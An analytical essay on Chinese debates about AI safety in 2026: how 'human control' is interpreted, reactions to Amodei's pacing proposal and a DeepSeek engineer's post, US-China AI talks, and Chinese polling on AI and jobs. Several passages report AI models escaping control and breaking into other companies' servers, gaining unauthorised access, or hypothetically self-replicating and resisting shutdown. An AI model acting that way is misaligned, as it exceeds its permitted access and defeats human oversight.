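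Another possible explanation is that the article was timed to precede Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later, on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and the article may have prepared officials for such an agreement. However, a Chinese-language theory journal would be a roundabout way to send Trump a message, and nothing in China's brief record of the meeting connects it to the article.

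One sign of a policy change would be Xi himself describing AI as a threat to human survival. Another would be the Cyberspace Administration requiring developers to test models for self-replication and deception before launch. The testing requirement would be stronger evidence, because companies would have to spend money on it and might have to delay their models.

### Whose control

In July 2026 Xi called on countries to build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* takes this as a sign that he has put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. In the Chinese phrase for "human control", 人类控制, "human" means humankind as opposed to machines. The phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, and Chinese texts differ on this.

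| Text | Who keeps control | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | The user | The final say over an agent's decisions |
| Zeng, July 2026 | People in general | Refusing to let AI decide for them |
| Xi, July 2026 | "Humans", through systems that governments would mostly run | Law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Chen, September 2026 | The Party and its security services, on the usual foreign reading | Stronger AI security |
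| Zhang Hongshi, December 2026 | Regulators first, then companies, industry bodies and the public | Audits, access rules and human intervention |

Zhang wants AI that is 受控于人、造福于民, "controlled by people and beneficial to the people". The Chinese uses two different words for "people". The first, 人, means human beings, and the second, 民, means the common people as opposed to those who govern them. The phrase identifies the common people as the beneficiaries of AI but describes those who control it only as human.

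In many situations the distinction makes no difference. If an AI copied itself to servers around the world and resisted attempts to shut it down, the user, the company and the Party would all have lost control. A Chinese official and an American engineer who both want to prevent this can cooperate without agreeing on who should govern China. For example, they could compare methods for detecting a model that copies itself.

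The answers conflict when the AI works as intended. Suppose a chatbot reports its users' political remarks to the police and stops whenever the police tell it to. An official could truthfully say that it remains under human control, because the police fully control it, even though its users have no control over it. A model that helps a dissident organise a protest is under that user's control, but Chen would regard it as a threat.

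This conflict also arises in Chinese policy on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 can run it without permission from Moonshot, Zhipu or the Cyberspace Administration, and none of them can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Meng praises open models in People's Daily and ends the same passage by hoping that AI will always remain under human control, but the humans who control an open model are whoever has a copy. The export limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July would restore some official control.

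## How American calls to slow down were received in 2026

The July escape of OpenAI's models strengthened American demands for slower AI development. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and paused parts of its testing infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). That month, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and other leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig quotes.

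Chinese media were more interested in the Chinese model that had helped to analyse the attack, and their coverage used the escape to argue for openness rather than a slower pace. Guancha ran the headline *OpenAI模型“越狱”攻击，救场的竟是中国AI工具* (2026), roughly "OpenAI models break out and attack, and the rescuer turns out to be a Chinese AI tool". The Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted experts who said that blocking technology could not address global AI risks. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), state media increasingly presented open models as the answer to an American-led "AI Iron Curtain".

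Washington and Beijing were meanwhile preparing to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks this fear comes from experience, since Washington had already used "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. Her column appeared on 10 September, two days before Amodei published his proposal, so the suspicion was not a reaction to it.

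### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's proposal

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, said he had resigned from Anthropic because "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of rushing to build superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, without adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that on the same day three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs.

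On 12 September Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would "require cooperation with China", as quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. But Amodei thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing the American lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen Qingrui cites in the Global Times. He also urged Washington to strengthen its controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories.

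Amodei was therefore asking China to help slow AI down and asking his own government to keep China behind in the meantime. Aschenbrenner had taken much the same position in 2024, when he argued that only a comfortable American lead would give anyone time for safety. An American who fears both superintelligence and the CCP has reason to make both requests, but a Chinese official would notice that they required only China to accept being second.

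### From "doomsday warning" to "fear-mongering"

The Global Times at first reported the alarm at Anthropic as straight news. The state news site Guangming Online carried its Chinese report on 10 September. The headline said that an American researcher had issued a "doomsday warning" (末日警告) that AI could destroy humanity "in the future" (将来). The report itself said the researchers feared this could happen within this decade, but did not see an imminent threat. The passage Cowhig translated does not suggest that the warning was a trick.

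Four days later the paper's English edition published Chen's attack on the American "race mind-set". Chen acknowledged the dangers of AI, listing four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as well as OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the paper that Washington was neglecting safety and long-term risks because it wanted to contain China. He added that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages.

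Recent statements by American leaders supported Xin's first point. The day before, Donald Trump had dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety.

Amodei's proposal came out between the two Global Times articles and probably explains much of the change in tone. Coxon's warning embarrassed American companies without harming China, but Amodei wanted something from Beijing. Some of the difference may also be because the first article was a short news item for Chinese readers and the second was a polemic for foreigners.

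The foreign ministry also responded on 14 September, when its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Americans generally took this as a rejection of the slowdown, and in practice it was. But Guo, as Chen reports his statement, neither denied that AI is dangerous nor mentioned the pace of development. Chen presents the statement as an answer to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, so Guo may have meant fear of China at least as much as fear of AI.

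Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported this refusal alongside Chen Yixin's essay on the dangers of AI, published that weekend. Beijing also released an update to its own AI risk framework, according to The News International. Chinese officials could therefore reject Amodei's remedy without denying that AI was risky. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

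The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing also trusts its own ability to control AI. If an AI went rogue, the state could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. The July escape gives reason to doubt this confidence. OpenAI could also have shut down its models, but they had broken into another company's servers before anyone stopped them.

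Criticism of Amodei continued for the rest of the month. On 17 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted a Global Times article as *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). A week later, experts in another Global Times article, which Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), said that the American executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," and predicted that none would really slow down.

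### Liu Shengyu's post

The most widely discussed Chinese response came from Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a DeepSeek engineer who writes kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out a model's calculations. On 13 September, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model, Liu published a post on his personal WeChat blog about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Irene Zhang (2026) translates the main passages in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay for ChinaTalk.

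Liu thinks society may move towards one of two extremes. The first is communism, in which AI greatly increases production and everyone lives better. He stops there, joking that the post might not get past the censors otherwise, which is odd because communism is the ruling party's official goal. The other extreme is *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city that corporations dominate. In that future, a few technology companies control most resources, and a tiny minority uses the best AI to come close to "machine ascension" while everyone else has only weak AI.

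He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because, he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." If he slacked off or deliberately delayed a model's training, other companies' models would still improve and end his career in the same way.

Many Americans reason the same way. Thompson often hears that America must slow down before AI escapes human control but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going. But Liu's rivals may include other Chinese companies, and his argument would hold for any laboratory with a competitor, even if the United States had no AI industry.

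Liu then asks readers to guess which of the two futures would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI, which he says, "to put it dramatically", would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He chose DeepSeek because it develops powerful AI and gives it away, which might pull the world back a little from the *Cyberpunk* ending. Zhang calls the Hitler comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

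The comparison also repeats an American argument for racing, but with a different adversary. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, and Aschenbrenner wants the free world to reach superintelligence before a dictatorship does. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Liu wants everyone to have cheap access to frontier AI. That might prevent a few companies from monopolizing it, but it wouldn't help if nobody could control the AI. The passages Zhang translates are about who owns AI and don't address that problem.

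### How Chinese readers received the post

The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, which dates it to 14 September. Zhang found the comments on the blog, Zhihu and the social media platform Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supportive. Readers praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist. Some described Anthropic as "techno-fascist" and "barely human". The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically.

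On 15 September Liu wrote that he had not written the post to attack Anthropic and that the views in it were only his own. He may have been protecting his employer. DeepSeek neither publicly supported him nor asked him to take the post down, and it was still on WeChat on 18 September. DeepSeek's researchers rarely speak in public about these subjects, so the post is valuable evidence that at least one of them expects to lose his craft to AI and dislikes the race, but it can't show how many of his colleagues agree. The comments don't represent Chinese opinion in general either, since people who follow a kernel engineer's blog mostly work in technology or want to.

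Readers of Yicai's English service learned much less. In Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026), Liu worries about his work and describes a paradox: the better his code, the faster the model develops and the sooner it replaces him. The article does not mention Anthropic, Hitler, communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*. Yicai Global, writing for foreigners, removed the American villain, much as AI Era removed the Chinese one when it summarised *AI 2027* for Chinese readers. Yicai Global may have been cautious, or its editors may have thought business readers cared more about jobs.

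### Looking for interests and missing beliefs

At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's views to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. She said Amodei was deeply committed to liberal democracy and thought the technology might multiply national power, so he wanted democracies to dominate AI and supported export controls against China. The man was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward? Then … nothing else?"

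Zhang thinks his reaction is typical. Political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs, papers and Twitter feeds as their American counterparts, but they look to balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do. She attributes this to conspiratorial thinking that dates from the Maoist decades. She doesn't consider their methods wrong, but she thinks they look for a coordinated plot against China and often miss both the sincerity of American beliefs and the quarrels between the people who hold them.

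Chinese commentary often ties Anthropic's statements to its business interests. An article translated into English by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, links Amodei's grand vision to the company's plans for the largest share sale in history, for which it reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market could exceed 30 trillion dollars. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that talk of runaway AI was a "packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation earlier in the year, 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document timed to help the company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

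Zhang argues that Chinese technologists make a different mistake. They grew up in an international field and until recently believed that Americans shared their mixture of technological idealism and business sense. They are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and many of the technologists conclude that hostility to China explains everything. Beijing's analysts thus tend to attribute Amodei's position to money and power, and the engineers tend to attribute it to ideology, but both explanations leave out the possibility that he is afraid of AI.

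The engineers' tone seems to have hardened. According to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, when Amodei commented on DeepSeek in an earlier dispute, many Chinese engineers thought he was not entirely wrong but had conveniently left out important facts, and they found his article "small-minded". "Barely human" is much harsher, although private WeChat groups of top engineers and public comment sections are different audiences.

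Zhang is persuasive about what Chinese readers miss, but Maoism isn't needed to explain their suspicion, because many Americans suspect the same people. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) addressed whether Coxon stood to profit from his warning. Several days before Guo used the word "fearmongering", Thorbecke told Silicon Valley to "tone down the fearmongering" if it did not intend to act on its own warnings. In both countries, people tend to suspect a commercial motive when a company describes its product as a danger to humanity.

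### How well the suspicion fits the evidence

Chinese critics usually make two accusations at once. They say that Amodei's plan would hold China back, and that the fear of AI is a pretext for it. The first is largely correct, and Amodei hardly hides it. Four pieces of evidence support it:

- Chip controls. Amodei had already argued for them in January, before he proposed pacing, and he asked for stronger ones in September.
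- Anthropic's policy paper of 14 May. It contrasts two futures for 2028, in one of which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and dominates the rules for AI. In a commentary for China's Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, point out that the company advised Washington to slow China's AI development instead of talking to Beijing.
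- Distillation. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of it, the American security agencies did so on 8 September, and Amodei asked for a crackdown four days later. Guancha's columnist considered this hypocritical because, he wrote, Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data that it collected without permission.
- The limit on the slowdown. A country that slows down only as far as its lead allows is still trying to stay ahead.

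Anthropic also has a commercial motive. The Global Times quotes JPMorgan analysts as saying that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American models while remaining free to download and much cheaper to run. Anthropic would gain from a slowdown if its Chinese rivals had to slow down too.

The evidence that the fear is a pretext is much weaker. Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so a higher valuation would earn him nothing, and his complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. The 1,300 employees asked for rules that would bind their own employers. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which invites regulation and lawsuits, though a cynic could also call it advertising for powerful AI.

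Trump's opposition is an even bigger problem for the idea of a coordinated American plan. He denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. At the same time, Global Times experts were saying that the slowdown was designed to contain China. If Amodei and the White House had agreed on a plan against China, Trump presumably would not have attacked it for helping China.

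The Global Times answered that Americans who favour a slowdown and those who oppose it both want American dominance and disagree only about methods. That may be true of their attitude to China, but it is useless as a test of motives. It treats both positions as ways of containing China, so no American statement about the pace of AI could count as evidence against it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, complained in the same article that Americans always assume others will do to them what they would do to others, but some Chinese experts were making a similar assumption about Americans.

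Ma's prediction that nobody will slow down is more useful because events can prove it wrong. Early evidence was mixed. OpenAI paused parts of its testing after the July escape, but that was a response to an accident. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Companies that only wanted to hold China back would have had little reason to negotiate this, though a near-agreement doesn't make anyone safer.

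Zhang is therefore probably right that Amodei is a sincere believer. Jeffrey Ding evidently also thinks conviction plays a large part, since he titled an issue of his newsletter *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* and opened it with memories of his years as an evangelical Christian. But sincerity should not reassure Beijing much. Someone who really believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world has a reason to keep the chip controls, while a businessman who used safety as an excuse might drop them for a good deal.

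Removing those conditions would make Amodei's proposal easier for China to discuss, but Beijing probably still wouldn't accept it. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, while the Chinese debate is mainly about control versus speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration want tighter control of data and information, while the planning and industry ministries want rapid adoption. None of these powerful bodies mainly aims to slow model development, and the Chinese researchers who worry most about frontier AI have much less influence.

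However, Chinese research on these risks is growing. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model released in the past year.

### What the governments agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too. Xi called on both countries to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. The summit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI, which each government described in its own words. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American description, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China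 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both that and the one from China's State Council.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

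Despite the American name, the two governments had not specifically agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the new name too. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash on the agreement, refers only to "artificial intelligence (AI)". A literal Chinese translation of the American name would have used 超级智能, the usual Chinese term for superintelligence.

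The incident channel has a clearer purpose. ChinaTechNews compares it to a nuclear hotline. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face's, the channel could help the Chinese government find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. But this would work only if someone had noticed the incident and was willing to admit it, and the announcements don't define what counts as an incident.

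Lee points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down, and Trump said after the summit that he still meant to outpace China. This suited Xi, who got talks on AI without the limits that Yuyuan Tantian had warned about, and Trump, who could leave the industry alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported the new dialogue for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, two weeks after Amodei had asked for Chinese cooperation, but the dialogue was more modest than the cooperation Amodei had wanted.

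Thorbecke had hoped that the talks would stay separate from the economic dispute, so that neither side could trade safety for tariffs or chips. But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that the AI agreements came out of the same summit as Chinese purchases of American coal, better tariff treatment for $30 billion worth of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. There is no sign that either side traded safety promises for economic concessions, but when one summit covers both subjects, a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

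Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where Liu and Widder had expected them to continue the AI dialogue. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day. The only concrete example came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said, according to jacquesthibs, that both sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. That would limit how armies may use AI, but not how fast laboratories develop it.

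## Jobs, human obsolescence and public optimism

Polls find more enthusiasm for AI in China than almost anywhere else, even though youth unemployment there is close to 17 per cent. Liu Shengyu expects to lose his craft to AI. American predictions that people will become useless, which AI Era once summed up as humans becoming NPCs, therefore reach a public that says it likes AI but has good reason to worry about jobs.

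### What the polls asked

In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China, agreement had risen nine points since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI. Agreement was 78 per cent in 2022, so it must have been about 87 per cent in 2025. The magazine Asterisk contrasts this with less than 45 per cent in the United States. A year later, Ipsos (2026) found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI and 77 per cent expected it to improve the economy.

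The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG got a lower figure from a similar question in a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that only 10 per cent in China thought the risks were greater, but 67 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes and 51 per cent had experienced or seen some.

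The public relations firm Edelman asked more varied questions. For Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025), it surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. These are some of the answers from three of them:

| Answer | China | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 87% | 67% | 32% |
| I embrace the growing use of AI | 54% | 35% | 17% |
| I reject the growing use of AI | 10% | 24% | 49% |
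| People like me will be left behind (poorest quarter only) | 36% | 33% | 65% |
| Generative AI is being forced on me (only those who trust AI) | 85% | 49% | 48% |
| I use AI at work at least weekly (employees only) | 60% | 61% | 37% |

The results in the first two rows depend heavily on wording. Edelman counted the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust, which put trust at 87 per cent. When the same people had to place themselves between rejecting and embracing AI, only 54 per cent embraced it and more than a third stayed in the middle. A headline based on the first figure makes China sound nearly unanimous, though it is far ahead of the United States on both measures.

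Chinese respondents are more positive about their own work than about the wider labour market, according to Ipsos. About two thirds of the Chinese employees in the Edelman poll said they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they were sure their employer was using it to raise productivity rather than to eliminate jobs. Only 39 per cent of Chinese respondents doubted that business leaders were being fully honest about job cuts, compared with 70 per cent of Americans.

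In Edelman's Trust Barometer (2026), the share of people in China who expect the next generation to be better off fell 13 points in a year, to 56 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, so the result can't show whether AI contributed to the drop. The Chinese figure was still more than twice the American figure of 21 per cent.

### Online panels and careful answers

Stanford HAI warns, in discussing the KPMG study, that online surveys in developing countries tend to reach too many young, urban and educated people. The study's finding that 93 per cent of Chinese employees intentionally use AI at work suggests the problem is serious in China. That figure is hard to believe in a country with more than 120 million manufacturing workers, so the sample must have consisted largely of people with office jobs. However, the researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled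 for age and education, so the sample probably exaggerates Chinese enthusiasm but does not fully account for it.

Political caution is harder to measure. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. In *Survey* (2024), they acknowledge that people in an authoritarian system may give the answer they think is wanted. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li worried mainly about two questions, on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, because the students' answers matched official preferences. Pollsters are cautious too. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

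Because the Chinese state promotes AI, a cautious respondent would presumably sound optimistic, but people elsewhere in Asia give similar answers under very different governments. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 79 per cent of Indians and 74 per cent of South Koreans were excited about AI, and South Koreans can criticise their government freely. Only 14 per cent of South Koreans expected AI to improve the job market, while 55 per cent expected it to make the job market worse. People can therefore be excited about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs, and a Chinese respondent who reports excitement may well expect this too.

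### Polls about extinction and superintelligence

The large international polls cover products, trust and work, and provide little evidence on whether people in China fear superintelligence. Two smaller Chinese surveys included questions about this fear.

Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race. About 17 per cent thought it could and 64 per cent disagreed, although half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day. The students also ranked AI last among several possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

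These were elite students who answered before DeepSeek's R1 or any of the four American essays had come out. They reported more worry in daily life than American adults had in an earlier survey with the same wording, which goes against the usual contrast between the two countries. Corvino and Li found that 49 per cent of the students were not worried or only somewhat worried, while 72 per cent of the American adults worried little or not at all.

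Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) polled a broader group for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). It collected 2,000 valid online responses in July and September 2025, with quotas for age, sex, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated 17 threats to China, including uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence becoming a reality. About 30 per cent rated this threat high or very high, and 38 per cent rated it low or very low. It ranked 13th, far behind strategic competition with the United States, which 60 per cent rated high or very high, but ahead of nuclear war, at 25 per cent.

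A good many respondents evidently took this unfamiliar danger seriously, even though it ranked 13th out of 17. But CISS asked about threats to China, so some of them may have been thinking of an American superintelligence or of accidents well short of extinction. No Chinese poll of this kind has yet measured opinion after the OpenAI escape of July 2026 or the Qiushi article in November.

### Practical use and official encouragement

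The New York Times suggests that people in China like AI because it is already useful to them. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital queues, and most leading models are free. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that people find AI interesting and useful, and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

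AI's usefulness is certainly part of the explanation. In the KPMG study, 82 per cent of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits, and Edelman found that people in the other four countries trusted AI much more if it had helped them. But Brazilian employees use AI at work as often as Chinese ones do, and only 35 per cent of Brazilians embrace its growing use, 19 points below the Chinese figure, so something else must account for that gap.

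The newspaper's other main explanation is that the government encourages enthusiasm and removes some reasons for doubt. Censors have deleted posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. Some parents said they let their children use AI toys because the government wouldn't allow the models to produce anything harmful. The polls are consistent with this confidence in the state. In the KPMG study, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, and 85 per cent of Corvino and Li's students wanted the government to regulate AI.

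Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, puts more weight on repression. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that surveys should not be taken at face value, because the Party has dismantled the independent organisations that could turn private worry into public pressure. China has no independent unions or digital rights groups to challenge AI companies. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned about data surveillance and a national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

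Wang's argument explains why China has few protests against AI better than it explains the poll results. A union can organise a strike, but people don't need one to say in an anonymous survey that they are concerned, as two thirds of KPMG's Chinese respondents did. Wang also notes that Chinese media can discuss job losses and scams, especially as problems of responsible governance. People in China therefore know that AI threatens jobs, though they may hear less about other harms.

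### The last bus

Asterisk's essay *China's Last Bus* argues that the apparent enthusiasm for AI is partly a habit people learned in the 1990s. When the state opened its factories to market competition, many could not survive, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs. The official slogan was 减员增效, "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". Besides their wages, workers lost the housing, medical care, childcare and most of the social life that their work unit had provided. The north-east suffered the worst damage, while the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich.

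Many people concluded that those who fell behind had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, in which every new opportunity looks like the final one and anyone who misses it is left behind for good. People saw English this way around 2000 and coding in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones.

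Chinese internet users use 内卷, or "involution", to describe competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Its supposed opposite is "lying flat", or refusing to compete. According to Asterisk, young people who say they are lying flat mostly haven't given up, because the pressure to compete is too strong. Someone under this pressure might sincerely call AI useful but learn to use it mainly out of fear. A poll that asks whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks would count them as an optimist.

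The best support for this theory comes from Edelman's survey, in which 85 per cent of the Chinese respondents who trust AI also feel that generative AI is being forced on them whether they want it or not. People who hold both views make up about 74 per cent of the whole Chinese sample. In the United States, the feeling of being forced is more common among people who distrust AI. Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with almost any statement, which would make them appear both trusting and coerced.

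Other results fit less well with the theory that fear of missing the bus explains Chinese enthusiasm for AI. Among the poorest quarter of people in China, 36 per cent say they will be left behind, against 65 per cent in the United States, though the theory might lead one to expect a higher share in China. Its defenders could reply that people who have just learned to use AI think they have caught up. Differences by age don't support the theory either, because Chinese people under 35 trust AI about as much as those over 55, who were adults during the layoffs. Asterisk argues that the mentality has since spread to all classes and regions, which would explain the similarity between age groups but also makes the theory harder to test.

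A comparison between the north-east and the Pearl River Delta would be a fairer test. If the layoffs taught people to embrace whatever comes next, north-easterners should report more pressure to use AI and less pleasure in it than people in the delta. Other useful comparisons would be South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia, where people are enthusiastic about AI and there were mass layoffs after the 1997 financial crisis. Indians are just as enthusiastic without such a history, so a memory of layoffs can't be necessary for enthusiasm.

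Governments, like individuals, fear missing out on AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes a Chinese article that says no locality wants to miss the AI industry. It also quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, who declared that Guangxi "cannot be absent". Some Chinese experts complain that this leads to wasteful competition between provinces.

The evidence so far suggests that much of the public's approval of AI probably comes from its usefulness and from confidence in the state, and that fear explains some of the rush to adopt it.

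### An American crash that stops at the border

On 22 February 2026 the American firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a thought experiment written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies quickly adopt AI and lay off office workers, whose spending then collapses. Software, payment and delivery companies suffer heavy losses. The scenario alarmed investors enough to push down the share prices of several technology and financial companies. Later that month, Chinese readers got a version written about them.

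Two days later Bob Chen, a venture capitalist and former economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a parody on his WeChat blog. Its Chinese title calls it an AI doomsday (末日) exercise, which is more dramatic than Citrini's "crisis". In English translation, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026) keeps the format of a report from 2028 and the American disaster, with unemployment at 10.2 per cent and shares more than 30 per cent below their 2026 peak. But China does not crash in Chen's version, and most of the text explains why each step that leads to the American crash would fail to lead to the next in China.

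The first link is mass layoffs. Of China's 740 million workers, Chen counts about 120 million in manufacturing and only about 30 million "true" white-collar workers, who do mentally demanding work in competitive private firms. He calls staff in government offices and state companies "pseudo white-collar" and argues that AI can't replace them because information about what they do isn't available to it. They receive instructions on paper, secrecy rules keep many digital files off-limits to AI, and nobody records their meetings, which produce only a few lines of text on a sheet of paper.

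American companies rent standard software, so an AI that can write it destroys a large industry. Chinese companies never took to renting software and insist on custom programs, which has ruined many investors. In Chen's 2028, this failure helps China because there is little of a software rental industry for AI to destroy. Some developers still lose their jobs, but they had long expected their careers to end at 35.

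In the American version, AI agents also put middlemen out of business by finding the best deal for each customer. In Chen's Chinese version, agents can't gather information across apps. WeChat won't let them read its blogs, and the shopping and travel platforms hide their information from one another. The heads of the internet companies meet in 2027 to agree on sharing data, but the talks fail at what becomes known as the "Wuzhen breakup dinner". Food delivery even benefits from AI, because every company that promotes an AI app gives away milk tea with it, which creates more delivery orders.

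The scenario's financial steps do not apply to China either. In the American scenario, AI agents avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent by paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Chinese payment fees are already low, and Beijing has blocked payment in stablecoins. Private lending also collapses in the American scenario, but Chinese regulators never allowed as much of it, and Chinese households have been paying down debt since 2022.

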